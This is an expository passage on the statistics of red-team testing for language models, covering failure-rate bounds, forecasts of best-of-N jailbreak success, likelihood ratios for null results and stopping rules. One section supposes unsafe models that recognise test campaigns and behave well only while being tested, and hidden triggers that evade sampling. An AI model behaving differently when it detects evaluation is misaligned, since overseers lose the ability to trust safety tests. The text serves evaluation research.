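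Many developers put safeguards in series, so that a harmful reply gets out only if, for example, both the model and an output filter fail. If each has passed 1,000 tests, each has a failure rate of at most about 0.3 percent. Multiplying these two bounds to get nine in a million assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a 2020 result that does not need this assumption. The system cannot fail more often than either safeguard, so the 2,000 tests together bound its failure rate at 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent.

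### What a low rate leaves open

Like any rate claim, this bound does not limit the worst case. If the team drew its million samples uniformly from the 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, the model could still fail on up to 3 × 10^94 of them, and an adversary who learns one such prompt can send it every time.

The bound is more useful against an adversary who searches the same way the team did. Suppose an attacker language model writes each prompt without feedback, and none of a million attempts works. By the bound, each attempt has at most a three in a million chance of succeeding, so an outsider running the same attacker would need at least 230,000 attempts for an even chance. A better attacker may need far fewer.

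A failure rate also does not measure harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* concludes that a record with no failures bounds the risk of a longer campaign only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause.

### When deployment differs from testing

The zero-failure bound applies only to the distribution that was sampled. Srivastava gives the example of an autonomous car that passes tests in which snow is rare and is then used by a driver who meets snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, a language model may be tested on prompts that contain little abusive language and then used by some people whose messages are mostly abusive.

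Srivastava's bound for *passive* testers, who draw inputs at random instead of choosing them, shows how large the resulting error can be. Let p be the probability of a trigger in testing and δ the probability of one in deployment. If a trigger costs 1 and any other input costs 0, then for any method of estimating the deployment risk from n test samples, there is a model on which the expected error is at least

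(δ/4)(1 − p)^n.

The two-models argument gives this bound and slightly more.

1. With probability (1 − p)^n, the sample contains no trigger, and the safe and unsafe models give the same answers.
2. The safe model's deployment risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is δ. Whatever number the tester reports, its distances from 0 and from δ add up to at least δ.
3. Averaged over the two models, the expected error is therefore at least (δ/2)(1 − p)^n, and on one of them it must be at least as large as the average.

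Srivastava's proof uses a cruder second step and loses a factor of two.

Suppose triggers make up one in ten million test inputs but one in a hundred inputs in deployment. After a million samples, the tester will probably have seen no failure and computed an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. Srivastava's bound on the error is 0.0023, so the error can be about 750 times as large as the tester's upper bound.

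To apply a test result to deployment, the team needs an assumption that links the two distributions. If no input is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most 100 times the rate in testing, and the bound rises from 3/n to 300/n. A bound on total variation distance helps less. Srivastava notes that a distance of t can shift the estimated risk by up to t, so a distance of only 0.01 can raise a bound of three in a million to about 1 percent.

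Test prompts can differ a great deal from ordinary prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from chatbot users. On a neural measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.19 with one another and 0.055 with the users' messages. Kaur adds that the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, which they were designed to imitate, but that no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

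### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each output failed. In a small sample, a prompt that gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries looks the same as one that never does, but the first is a problem for a service with a billion users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If each output is scored only as a failure or not, this probability is the prompt's score f(x).

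Measuring how often a model fails takes many sampled replies, unless the tester has token probabilities and one specific harmful reply in mind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples by importance sampling. The tester creates an unsafe version of the model, samples its replies, and weights each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply one time in ten and the original one time in a million, the tester needs about ten samples to see it once, instead of a million, and gives each occurrence a weight of 0.00001. The estimate misses any harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never writes.

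The same idea works less well for finding rare prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest events, so the estimate is zero. An alternative is to split a rare event into stages. For example, a probability of one in a million can be the product of six conditional probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The tester needs partial failures to define the stages, so this method doesn't help with a lone hidden trigger, which has no partial failures.

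Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities to forecast the highest one that a much larger set of prompts will contain.

1. Draw m prompts at random and measure the elicitation probability u of each.
2. Convert each u to −ln(−ln u), which increases with u.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each value.
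4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N to forecast the highest elicitation probability among N prompts.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^(−6) among 100 prompts and 10^(−4) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the method's assumption it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

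| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | one in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | one in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | one in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | one in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked four Claude models, two of them without safety training, about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72 percent were within a factor of ten. The method fits a line to the top ten prompts. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

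The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Larger samples reduced the average error, which fell from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude for forecasts about 10,000 prompts when the sample grew from 100 to 1,000.

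Those experiments counted one specific harmful reply per topic. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75 percent of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

The longest of these extrapolations cover about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of prompts, but such a forecast is hard to check before release.

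The forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail of the distribution. According to extreme value theory, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which produces the straight line. They support this choice by the quality of the forecasts and by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

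Even if the assumption holds far enough into the tail, the top ten prompts in a small sample may not reach that far. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that always works. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt, and if it doesn't, the trigger has no effect on the fitted line. A deployment with 100,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of including one. The forecast also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that adversaries may adapt.

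### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker with a particular goal can keep trying. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets past a model at least once in N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own success probability per attempt, θ, and that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β.

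All N attempts at a request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. SABER estimates α from the number of successes in n attempts at each request. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in those attempts, the forecast is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts. If α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80 percent, and if α = 1, it is 96 percent. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so further attempts add successes slowly. (One passage by Feng and colleagues has this backwards and associates a small α with rapid growth.)

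The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation succeeded less often on the first attempt than text from a model trained to write attacks, but more often by the fifteenth. A tester who compares only single attempts would therefore misjudge which attack works better for an adversary who keeps trying.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then used only 100 to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The errors listed for the 12 combinations average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with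 no success in 100 attempts will never have one.

SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5 percent and the true value was 88.6. Feng and colleagues say its errors are more often underestimates. Extrapolating by a factor of ten is also a much smaller step than Jones and colleagues attempted, and it only covers further attempts at the same requests, not new requests.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The fitted formula assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so its forecast approaches 100 percent for any α above zero. Feng and colleagues offer a version that adds a share of unbreakable requests, so its forecast levels off below 100 percent. But researchers cannot use a finite number of attempts to distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in a billion tries.

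SABER is of little use when no attempt at any request succeeds, because the best fit then puts all the success probabilities at zero and the forecast is zero for every N. The team learns more from the zero-failure bound, which still allows for a positive failure rate.

### How much a null result should change a belief

A team may want to know how strongly a null result supports the view that a model is safe. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial of a test finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. If n independent trials all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

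[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and each halving of them counts as one bit of evidence. The table's values come directly from the formula.

| Test that found nothing | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, rare failure | 520 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
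| Fixed prompts, common failure | 520 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 3.78 |
| Fixed prompts, very rare failure | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| One adaptive campaign | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 |

AdvBench contains 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model fails on one prompt in a thousand, an acceptable model fails on one in two thousand, and the team initially thinks both equally likely. If the model passes all 520 prompts, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 50 to 44 percent. If it instead withstands one campaign by an attacker who breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, the probability falls from 50 to 10 percent. The model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts to lower the probability that far.

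Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and that choice accounts for much of the contrast. The two prompt rates differ by a factor of two, and the campaign rates by a factor of nine. If acceptable models never failed on the fixed prompts, the clean run would provide 0.75 bits instead of 0.38.

A fixed set of prompts works well for detecting common failures. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would fail about five times in 520, so a run with no failures is strong evidence that the model's failure rate is lower than that. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether.

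An attack's failure is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the attack succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. An attack that breaks 90 percent of both has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its failure provides no evidence either way. Published attack success rates are therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a null result with the same attack provides.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 clean prompts when unsafe models fail once in a hundred prompts and 92,097 when they fail once in 10,000. A million clean prompts are enough if unsafe models fail more than about nine times in a million.

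### Counting trials

An adaptive campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier replies and so the prompts are not independent. q₁ therefore describes the success of the whole campaign. Counting each prompt as a trial with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 would inflate the evidence from 3.17 bits to 317. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed and must carry nothing over from the first.

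If the team divides its million queries into 1,000 such campaigns of 1,000 queries each, and none finds a failure, the zero-failure bound applies with n = 1,000. Another campaign of the same kind then has at most a 0.3 percent chance of finding one.

Even separate campaigns may provide less evidence than the formula implies, because raising the ratio to the power n assumes that the attacker has the same chance against every unsafe model. Suppose instead that an attacker always breaks nine out of ten unsafe models and never breaks the tenth. Then q₁ is 0.9, and the formula is correct for the first clean campaign. Further clean campaigns add no evidence, because any unsafe model that survived the first will survive them all.

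Fixed prompts are often correlated too, because test writers produce many variants of one template. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The 0.38 bits shrink to 0.11. If the million queries consist of 10,000 templates with 100 variants each, at the same correlation, they are worth about 92,000 independent prompts, and the zero-failure bound rises from 3 to about 33 in a million. Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

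### Testing the test

To know q₁, the team has to run the same test on a model it knows is unsafe, such as one trained to misbehave. Without this positive control, nobody can tell whether a null result comes from a safe model or a weak test. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

A few control runs leave considerable uncertainty about q₁. If ten campaigns against the control model all succeed, the 95 percent lower bound on q₁ is 0.05^(1/10), or 0.74. If q₁ is 0.74 instead of 0.9 and q₀ is still 0.1, one clean campaign provides 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

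Kaur considers q₀ even harder to measure, because the team would need models it already knows are acceptable. A cautious team can use an upper limit for q₀, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. The positive control also has to resemble the failures the team fears. A crudely trained control model may be much easier to break than a model with a subtle hidden trigger, which would make the measured q₁ too high.

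The measured q₁ is also too high if the real model recognises tests and the control does not. Suppose an unsafe model detects half of the campaigns and behaves well during them. The true q₁ is then 0.45 instead of 0.9, and a clean campaign provides only 0.71 bits of evidence. If the model detected every campaign, a clean result would even be slight evidence that the model is unsafe, because acceptable models occasionally produce a failure and this one never would. This concern is plausible given what Anthropic's audit found about test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2.

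More campaigns may not solve this problem. If a model switches to the same careful policy whenever its input looks like a test, all of the campaigns will miss the same failures. Kaur says the most important open question for these results is how valuable adaptive testing is for rare failures.

### What developers disclose

In a preliminary review, Kaur looked for these quantities in nine system cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result came with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

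Exact counts can still be hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are treated as independent, the failure rate per prompt is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters most to them, and it cannot be calculated from the card.

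Recent disclosures state many of their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the card for Claude Opus 5, it assesses overall alignment risk as "very low". In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. These judgments may be sound, but a reader cannot convert them into a likelihood ratio.

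Some disclosures give rates, such as OpenAI's report that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of such a figure depends on the number of requests. With 200 independent requests, the 95 percent interval would run from about 87 to 95 percent, and with 2,000, from about 90 to 93. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, not the further safeguards OpenAI places around the model.

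The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Fable 5, reports a 0.41 percent success rate for adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The implied risk from a persistent attacker depends heavily on whether 0.41 percent is the rate per attempt or per scenario. If it is per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, that attacker almost always fails.

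Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting null results that lists the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between trials, q₁ with a description of the positive control, and q₀. Kaur argues that laboratories already have the necessary data, which seems optimistic for q₀. Anthropic has stated that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5. The most useful entries for that statement would be the number of independent campaigns and how often the same testers succeed against a model known to have such a jailbreak.

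## When to stop searching

A stopping rule determines after each query whether the search continues, based on the results so far. The most common rules do not measure how much is left to find, so readers of a red-team report may be wrong to assume that the search ended because little was left.

### A spent budget and a run without improvement

The vast majority of Bayesian optimization runs stop when they have used up a fixed budget, according to Wilson (2024) in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*. A red team that stops this way can claim that the worst case scores at least as high as the highest score found. Any further claim has to come from how the team chose its inputs, such as the tolerance of a grid or the zero-failure bound for a random sample. A fixed budget has a statistical advantage because the team sets it before seeing any scores, so a lucky streak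 cannot end the search early.

Another common rule is to stop after a certain number of queries without a higher score. Suppose a team can run up to a million queries, draws prompts at random, and stops after 10,000 queries in a row without improvement. One prompt in ten scores 0.3, one in 100,000 scores 0.95, and the rest score 0. The team will almost certainly find a prompt that scores 0.3 within the first hundred queries, and there is a 90 percent chance that none of the next 10,000 will score 0.95. So the team will probably stop after about 10,000 queries and report a worst score of 0.3. If it had run all million, it would have had a 99.995 percent chance of finding a prompt that scores 0.95.

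Long plateaus are normal in a random search. If no two scores are equal, a second million random queries has a 50 percent chance of beating the best score from the first million, whatever the distribution of scores, because the highest of the two million is equally likely to be in either half. Plateaus grow longer as the search goes on, so a rule that stops after a fixed number of queries without improvement will eventually stop during an ordinary plateau. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) studies the same problem in software testing, where the question is how likely a test run is to find a larger difference in behaviour than the largest so far if it continues.

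If the queries are independent random draws, a run without improvement does support a rate claim. The count restarts each time the best score rises, and each restart gives the stopping rule another chance to be met by luck. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 100 allows at most 100 such chances, so the team can keep the total risk of error at 5 percent by allowing 0.05 percent for each. After 10,000 queries without improvement, it can then claim that at most ln(2,000)/10,000, or 0.076 percent, of prompts beat the best score. This claim is true in the example, where the share is 0.001 percent. An adaptive attacker's queries are not independent, so its plateau supports no such claim and may only mean that this attacker has stopped finding new approaches.

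### Checking repeatedly

The extra chances in that calculation come from *optional stopping*, which means deciding when to stop by looking at the results. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 5 percent risk of error when the tester fixes the sample size in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

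Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts, and a team wants to claim that it fails on fewer. A sample of 300 prompts without a failure would support the claim, with a 4.9 percent risk of error. But if the team starts a new count whenever a prompt fails, perhaps because it considers the failure a fluke, each count has a 4.9 percent chance of reaching 300 prompts without a failure. After 14 counts, which take about 1,300 prompts in total, the team has had an even chance of making the false claim.

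Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. To test the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1 percent, the team could proceed as follows.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. After each harmless reply, multiply the wealth by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. After each failure, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.2 percent, divided by its probability at 1 percent.
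3. Reject the hypothesis if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the failure rate is 1 percent or more, the bet does not make money on average. By Ville's inequality, a wealth that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check its wealth after every prompt and stop whenever it likes, while keeping the risk of a false rejection to at most 5 percent. Statisticians call such a wealth process an *e-process*, and they call its value when the test stops an *e-value*.

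This bet needs 373 prompts if none fails, and each failure adds about 200. A team could instead bet everything on there being no failures, multiplying its wealth by 1/0.99 after each harmless reply and by 0 after a failure. Its wealth would reach 20 after 299 harmless replies, the same number that the zero-failure bound requires. The team can therefore stop at any point if no prompt has failed and still use that bound, as long as it would have made no claim after a failure. After a failure, the team has nothing left to bet and may not simply start again.

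*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand candlestick price charts, uses the same threshold. It lists "the budget ran out" and "the run looked done" among the reasons for stopping that leave the test valid. Because results within one episode can depend on each other, the valid version of its test places one bet per episode. A red team should similarly place one bet per adaptive campaign.

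Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to auditors who choose each case based on earlier results. Their first hypothesis is that the model performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of use. Because the hypothesis covers all of these groups, the auditor can bet against any that looks weak. Suppose the required accuracy is 90 percent and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is 60 percent. Each wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 4 and each right answer multiplies it by 2/3, so three wrong answers in a row raise it from 1 to 64 and refute the hypothesis. Their experiments sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

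Passing the audit requires a different test, whose hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will, within a set budget, settle on groups where the model performs too poorly. The model passes this auditor's audit if the auditor's bets refute that hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies good performance on every large enough group only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is sure to settle on a weak group whenever one exists. They warn against broad claims of robustness when the auditor is weak. Even a perfect auditor could miss a single failing prompt, because the hypothesis covers only groups of at least the stated size.

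### Stopping on a certificate

A certificate rule stops the search when an upper bound on the scores of all inputs is at most ε above the best score found. The Piyavskii–Shubert method and certified DOO both use this rule. If the assumed Lipschitz constant is correct, the bound is valid after every query, so whenever the rule stops the search, no input scores more than ε above the best score found.

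With a Gaussian process, the upper bound depends on a prior and holds only with a stated probability. Wilson's rule stops the search when some input has a probability of at least 1 − δ, under the Gaussian process, of being within ε of the maximum.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the scores so far and pick a promising input.
2. Draw a random function from the posterior, find its maximum, and note whether the chosen input comes within ε of it.
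3. Repeat until a confidence interval shows whether the share of functions for which it does is above or below the required level.
4. If the share is high enough, stop. Otherwise query another input and return to step 1.

The required level is slightly above 1 − δ, to leave room for errors in estimating the share from random draws. Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and that the input it returns meets the criterion. The proof assumes that the inputs form a cube, that the kernel does not change too abruptly, and that the queries would become dense if the search never ended. The guarantee also holds only "under the model", and Wilson warns that a bad model is likely to stop the search much too soon or far too late.

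In his experiments, the target was a 95 percent success rate, usually with a tolerance of 0.1. When the functions came from a Gaussian process with known parameters, the rule succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of runs in up to six dimensions. On noisy six-dimensional functions, the median run found a good enough input after 65 queries but stopped only after 235, so most queries went into confirming the result.

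The rule was less reliable when the program had to learn the parameters. The success rate fell to 88 and 92 percent on two sets of four-dimensional functions, and to 64 percent on Hartmann-6, a standard six-dimensional test function. In a third of the Hartmann-6 runs, the program overestimated the function's smoothness and settled on a local optimum. Wilson recommends more cautious priors, with shorter length scales and larger variances.

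Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, derive a stopping rule for searches that use the upper-confidence rule, which queries the input x with the highest μ(x) + cσ(x). If the confidence bounds hold, the maximum of f is at most μ(x) + cσ(x), and f(x) is at least μ(x) − cσ(x). So f(x) is within 2cσ(x) of the maximum, apart from a small correction for continuous spaces. The search can stop when this bound falls below ε.

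Wang and colleagues reduce the distance between the bounds by about 30 percent. Their lower bound can use a smaller multiplier than the upper bound because it only has to hold at x, not across the whole space. In their four-dimensional example, the multipliers after 20 queries are 10.2 for the upper bound and 3.7 for the lower. If σ(x) is 0.01, the distance is 0.138, compared with 0.203 under the older bound. For a search with a tolerance of 0.1 to stop, σ(x) would still have to fall to about 0.007.

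With probability at least 1 − δ, the tighter bound holds after every query, so the team can check it as often as it likes. If the team decides in advance when to check, the bound can be tighter still. The bound mainly assumes that f is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. It also requires the noise to be independent and normally distributed, and f to be very unlikely to be extremely steep.

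Wang and colleagues compared their rule with Wilson's over 50 runs per problem. The table gives the average number of queries before stopping and, in brackets, the share of runs whose best input was within 0.1 of the optimum. The target for that share was 95 percent.

| Problem | Budget | Wang and colleagues' rule | Wilson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, parameters known | 128 | 77 (100%) | 6 (98%) |
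| 2 dimensions, parameters learned | 128 | 29 (94%) | 6 (88%) |
| 6 dimensions, parameters known | 512 | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) |
| 6 dimensions, parameters learned | 512 | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) |
| Levy function, 4 dimensions | 96 | 49 (42%) | 46 (42%) |

In six dimensions with known parameters, Wang and colleagues' rule was reliable but saved only 6 percent of the budget. When the program had to learn the parameters, the rule stopped far earlier and was wrong in more than a quarter of the runs. On the Levy function, a standard test problem with many local optima, both rules stopped about halfway through the budget and failed in more than half of the runs. Without a stopping rule, runs used all 96 queries and succeeded 98 percent of the time.

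### Tuning the model on the scores it certifies

Reliability drops because the guarantees assume that the statistical model was fixed before the search, but in practice the program tunes it to the scores and applies the guarantees anyway. The program issues a certificate when the model's upper bound is low, so it does so too readily in runs where the scores happen to make the function look smoother than it is.

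Tavory and Cohen (2026), in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, call this practice fit-then-certify and propose a repair.

1. Before the search, declare a list of models, each with all its parameters fixed.
2. Before each query, have every model set a limit that the next score should exceed with a probability of at most q.
3. After the query, update each model's e-process. A score above the limit multiplies the wealth by 1 + η(1 − q), and any other score multiplies it by 1 − ηq, where η is the size of the bet.
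4. Delete a model when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted risk of deleting a valid model.
5. Stop when the largest upper bound among the surviving models is at most ε above a lower bound on the score of the best input found. If no model survives, issue no certificate.

For example, with q = 0.05 and η = 4, a score above the limit multiplies the wealth by 4.8, and any other score multiplies it by 0.8. If δ is 0.05 and a model's first two scores are both above the limit, the wealth reaches 23 and the model fails the test.

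The last step uses a lower bound on the best input's score because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. It uses the largest upper bound among the surviving models, rather than the best-fitting model's, because choosing a favourable survivor would bring back the original error. If at least one declared model is valid, the probability of ever issuing a false certificate is at most the sum of three risks the team sets in advance: that the lower bound is wrong, that the valid model's upper bound is wrong, and that the test deletes the valid model. Adding models does not increase this total, but it can make the certificate harder to obtain.

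Tavory and Cohen tested the repaired method on 512 runs in three dimensions. It issued a correct certificate in 28.0 percent of runs and a false one in 9.1 percent, compared with 26.7 and 18.3 percent for fit-then-certify. The repair therefore halved the risk of a false certificate without reducing the number of correct ones. But about a quarter of the certificates it issued were still false (9.1 out of 37.1), compared with 41 percent for fit-then-certify. The guarantee does not limit this share, which matters to anyone relying on a certificate.

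The method deletes a declared model only if the scores it predicted were too low. If a language model scores 0 on every query, the method deletes none of the declared models, and the certificate depends entirely on the one with the highest upper bound. In the earlier example, three scores of 0 gave an upper bound of 0.08 with a long length scale and 0.6 with a short one. A team that had declared both models would have to use 0.6 and continue searching. It would avoid the false certificate only because it had included the short length scale.

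The experiments covered two to four dimensions. Tavory and Cohen conclude that with only tens or hundreds of queries in more than a few dimensions, the valid outcome is often to abstain from issuing a certificate, unless the team declares that the function has a simpler structure. Prompts have far more dimensions, so a red team that applied this rule honestly to a language model should expect no certificate.

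### Counting discoveries

Other rules depend on how often the search finds something new, not on the scores. *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods* (Boender and Rinnooy Kan, 1987) studies searches that repeatedly pick a random starting point and climb from there to a local optimum. Each optimum has a region of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. If n climbs have found w different optima, the rules use only n and w to estimate what the search has missed.

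Under their prior, every number of optima is equally likely, and so is every division of the space among them. After n climbs have found w different optima, the expected total number of optima is w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2), and the expected share of starting points that lead to an undiscovered optimum is w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)). If 100 climbs have found ten optima, the expected total is 11.25 and the expected share is 1.1 percent.

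A simple rule is to stop when the expected number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. If ten optima have been found, this rule ends the search at the 233rd climb. At that point the probability that none is missing is only 62 percent, even if the prior is right. Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derived rules that weigh the effort of further climbs against the loss from missing an optimum. They tested four such rules on seven standard functions with between two and ten optima. Finding each new optimum took roughly twice as many climbs as finding the one before. On the function with ten optima, three of the four rules stopped too early, and the fourth ran about twice as long as necessary.

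These estimates depend heavily on the prior. Suppose 1,000 climbs on a well-behaved language model all end on the same plateau of harmless replies. If the plateau counts as one optimum, the expected undiscovered share is two in a million. The zero-failure bound for the same climbs is 3,000 in a million. The first figure is an average and the second is a 95 percent limit, but most of the difference comes from a prior under which a second optimum would probably have a large region of attraction, whereas red teams worry about failures with tiny ones.

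The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a prior. Suppose a team makes n independent attempts with the same attacker and sorts the failures into types. The estimated probability that the next attempt reveals a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n. Any of the attempts could equally have come last, and the last attempt reveals a new type only if no other attempt found it. The share of attempts that found a type seen only once therefore indicates how often a further attempt would find a new type.

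If 40 types each appear exactly once in 10,000 attempts, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. A team might decide to stop when this figure falls below 0.5 percent. But Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove an error bound that holds for every distribution of types. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value exceeds the estimate by no more than

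(1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n).

With 95 percent confidence and 10,000 attempts, the error bound is about 5 percentage points, so the team can claim only that the next attempt has at most a 5.5 percent chance of revealing a new type. A million attempts would reduce the bound to 0.5 points.

The typical error is smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error on the least favourable distribution is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 10,000 attempts, that is an error of about 0.8 percentage points, still twice the estimate. No method can reduce this worst-case error below 0.5 points.

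The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type, because finer distinctions produce more types that appear only once. It measures how likely a new type is, not how bad it would be. It applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, places the same restriction on its use of Good–Turing.

### Residual risk when the search learns

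Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop *fuzzing*, or running a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. In a campaign that has found no bugs, the *residual risk* is the probability that the next input triggers one. Testers can't estimate this directly without having found a bug, so Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates the probability that the next input does something new, such as running a part of the program that no earlier input reached. If each bug also counts as a discovery, this *discovery probability* is at least as high as the residual risk.

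According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate describes the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. Like the zero-failure bound, it does not cover better-equipped attackers.

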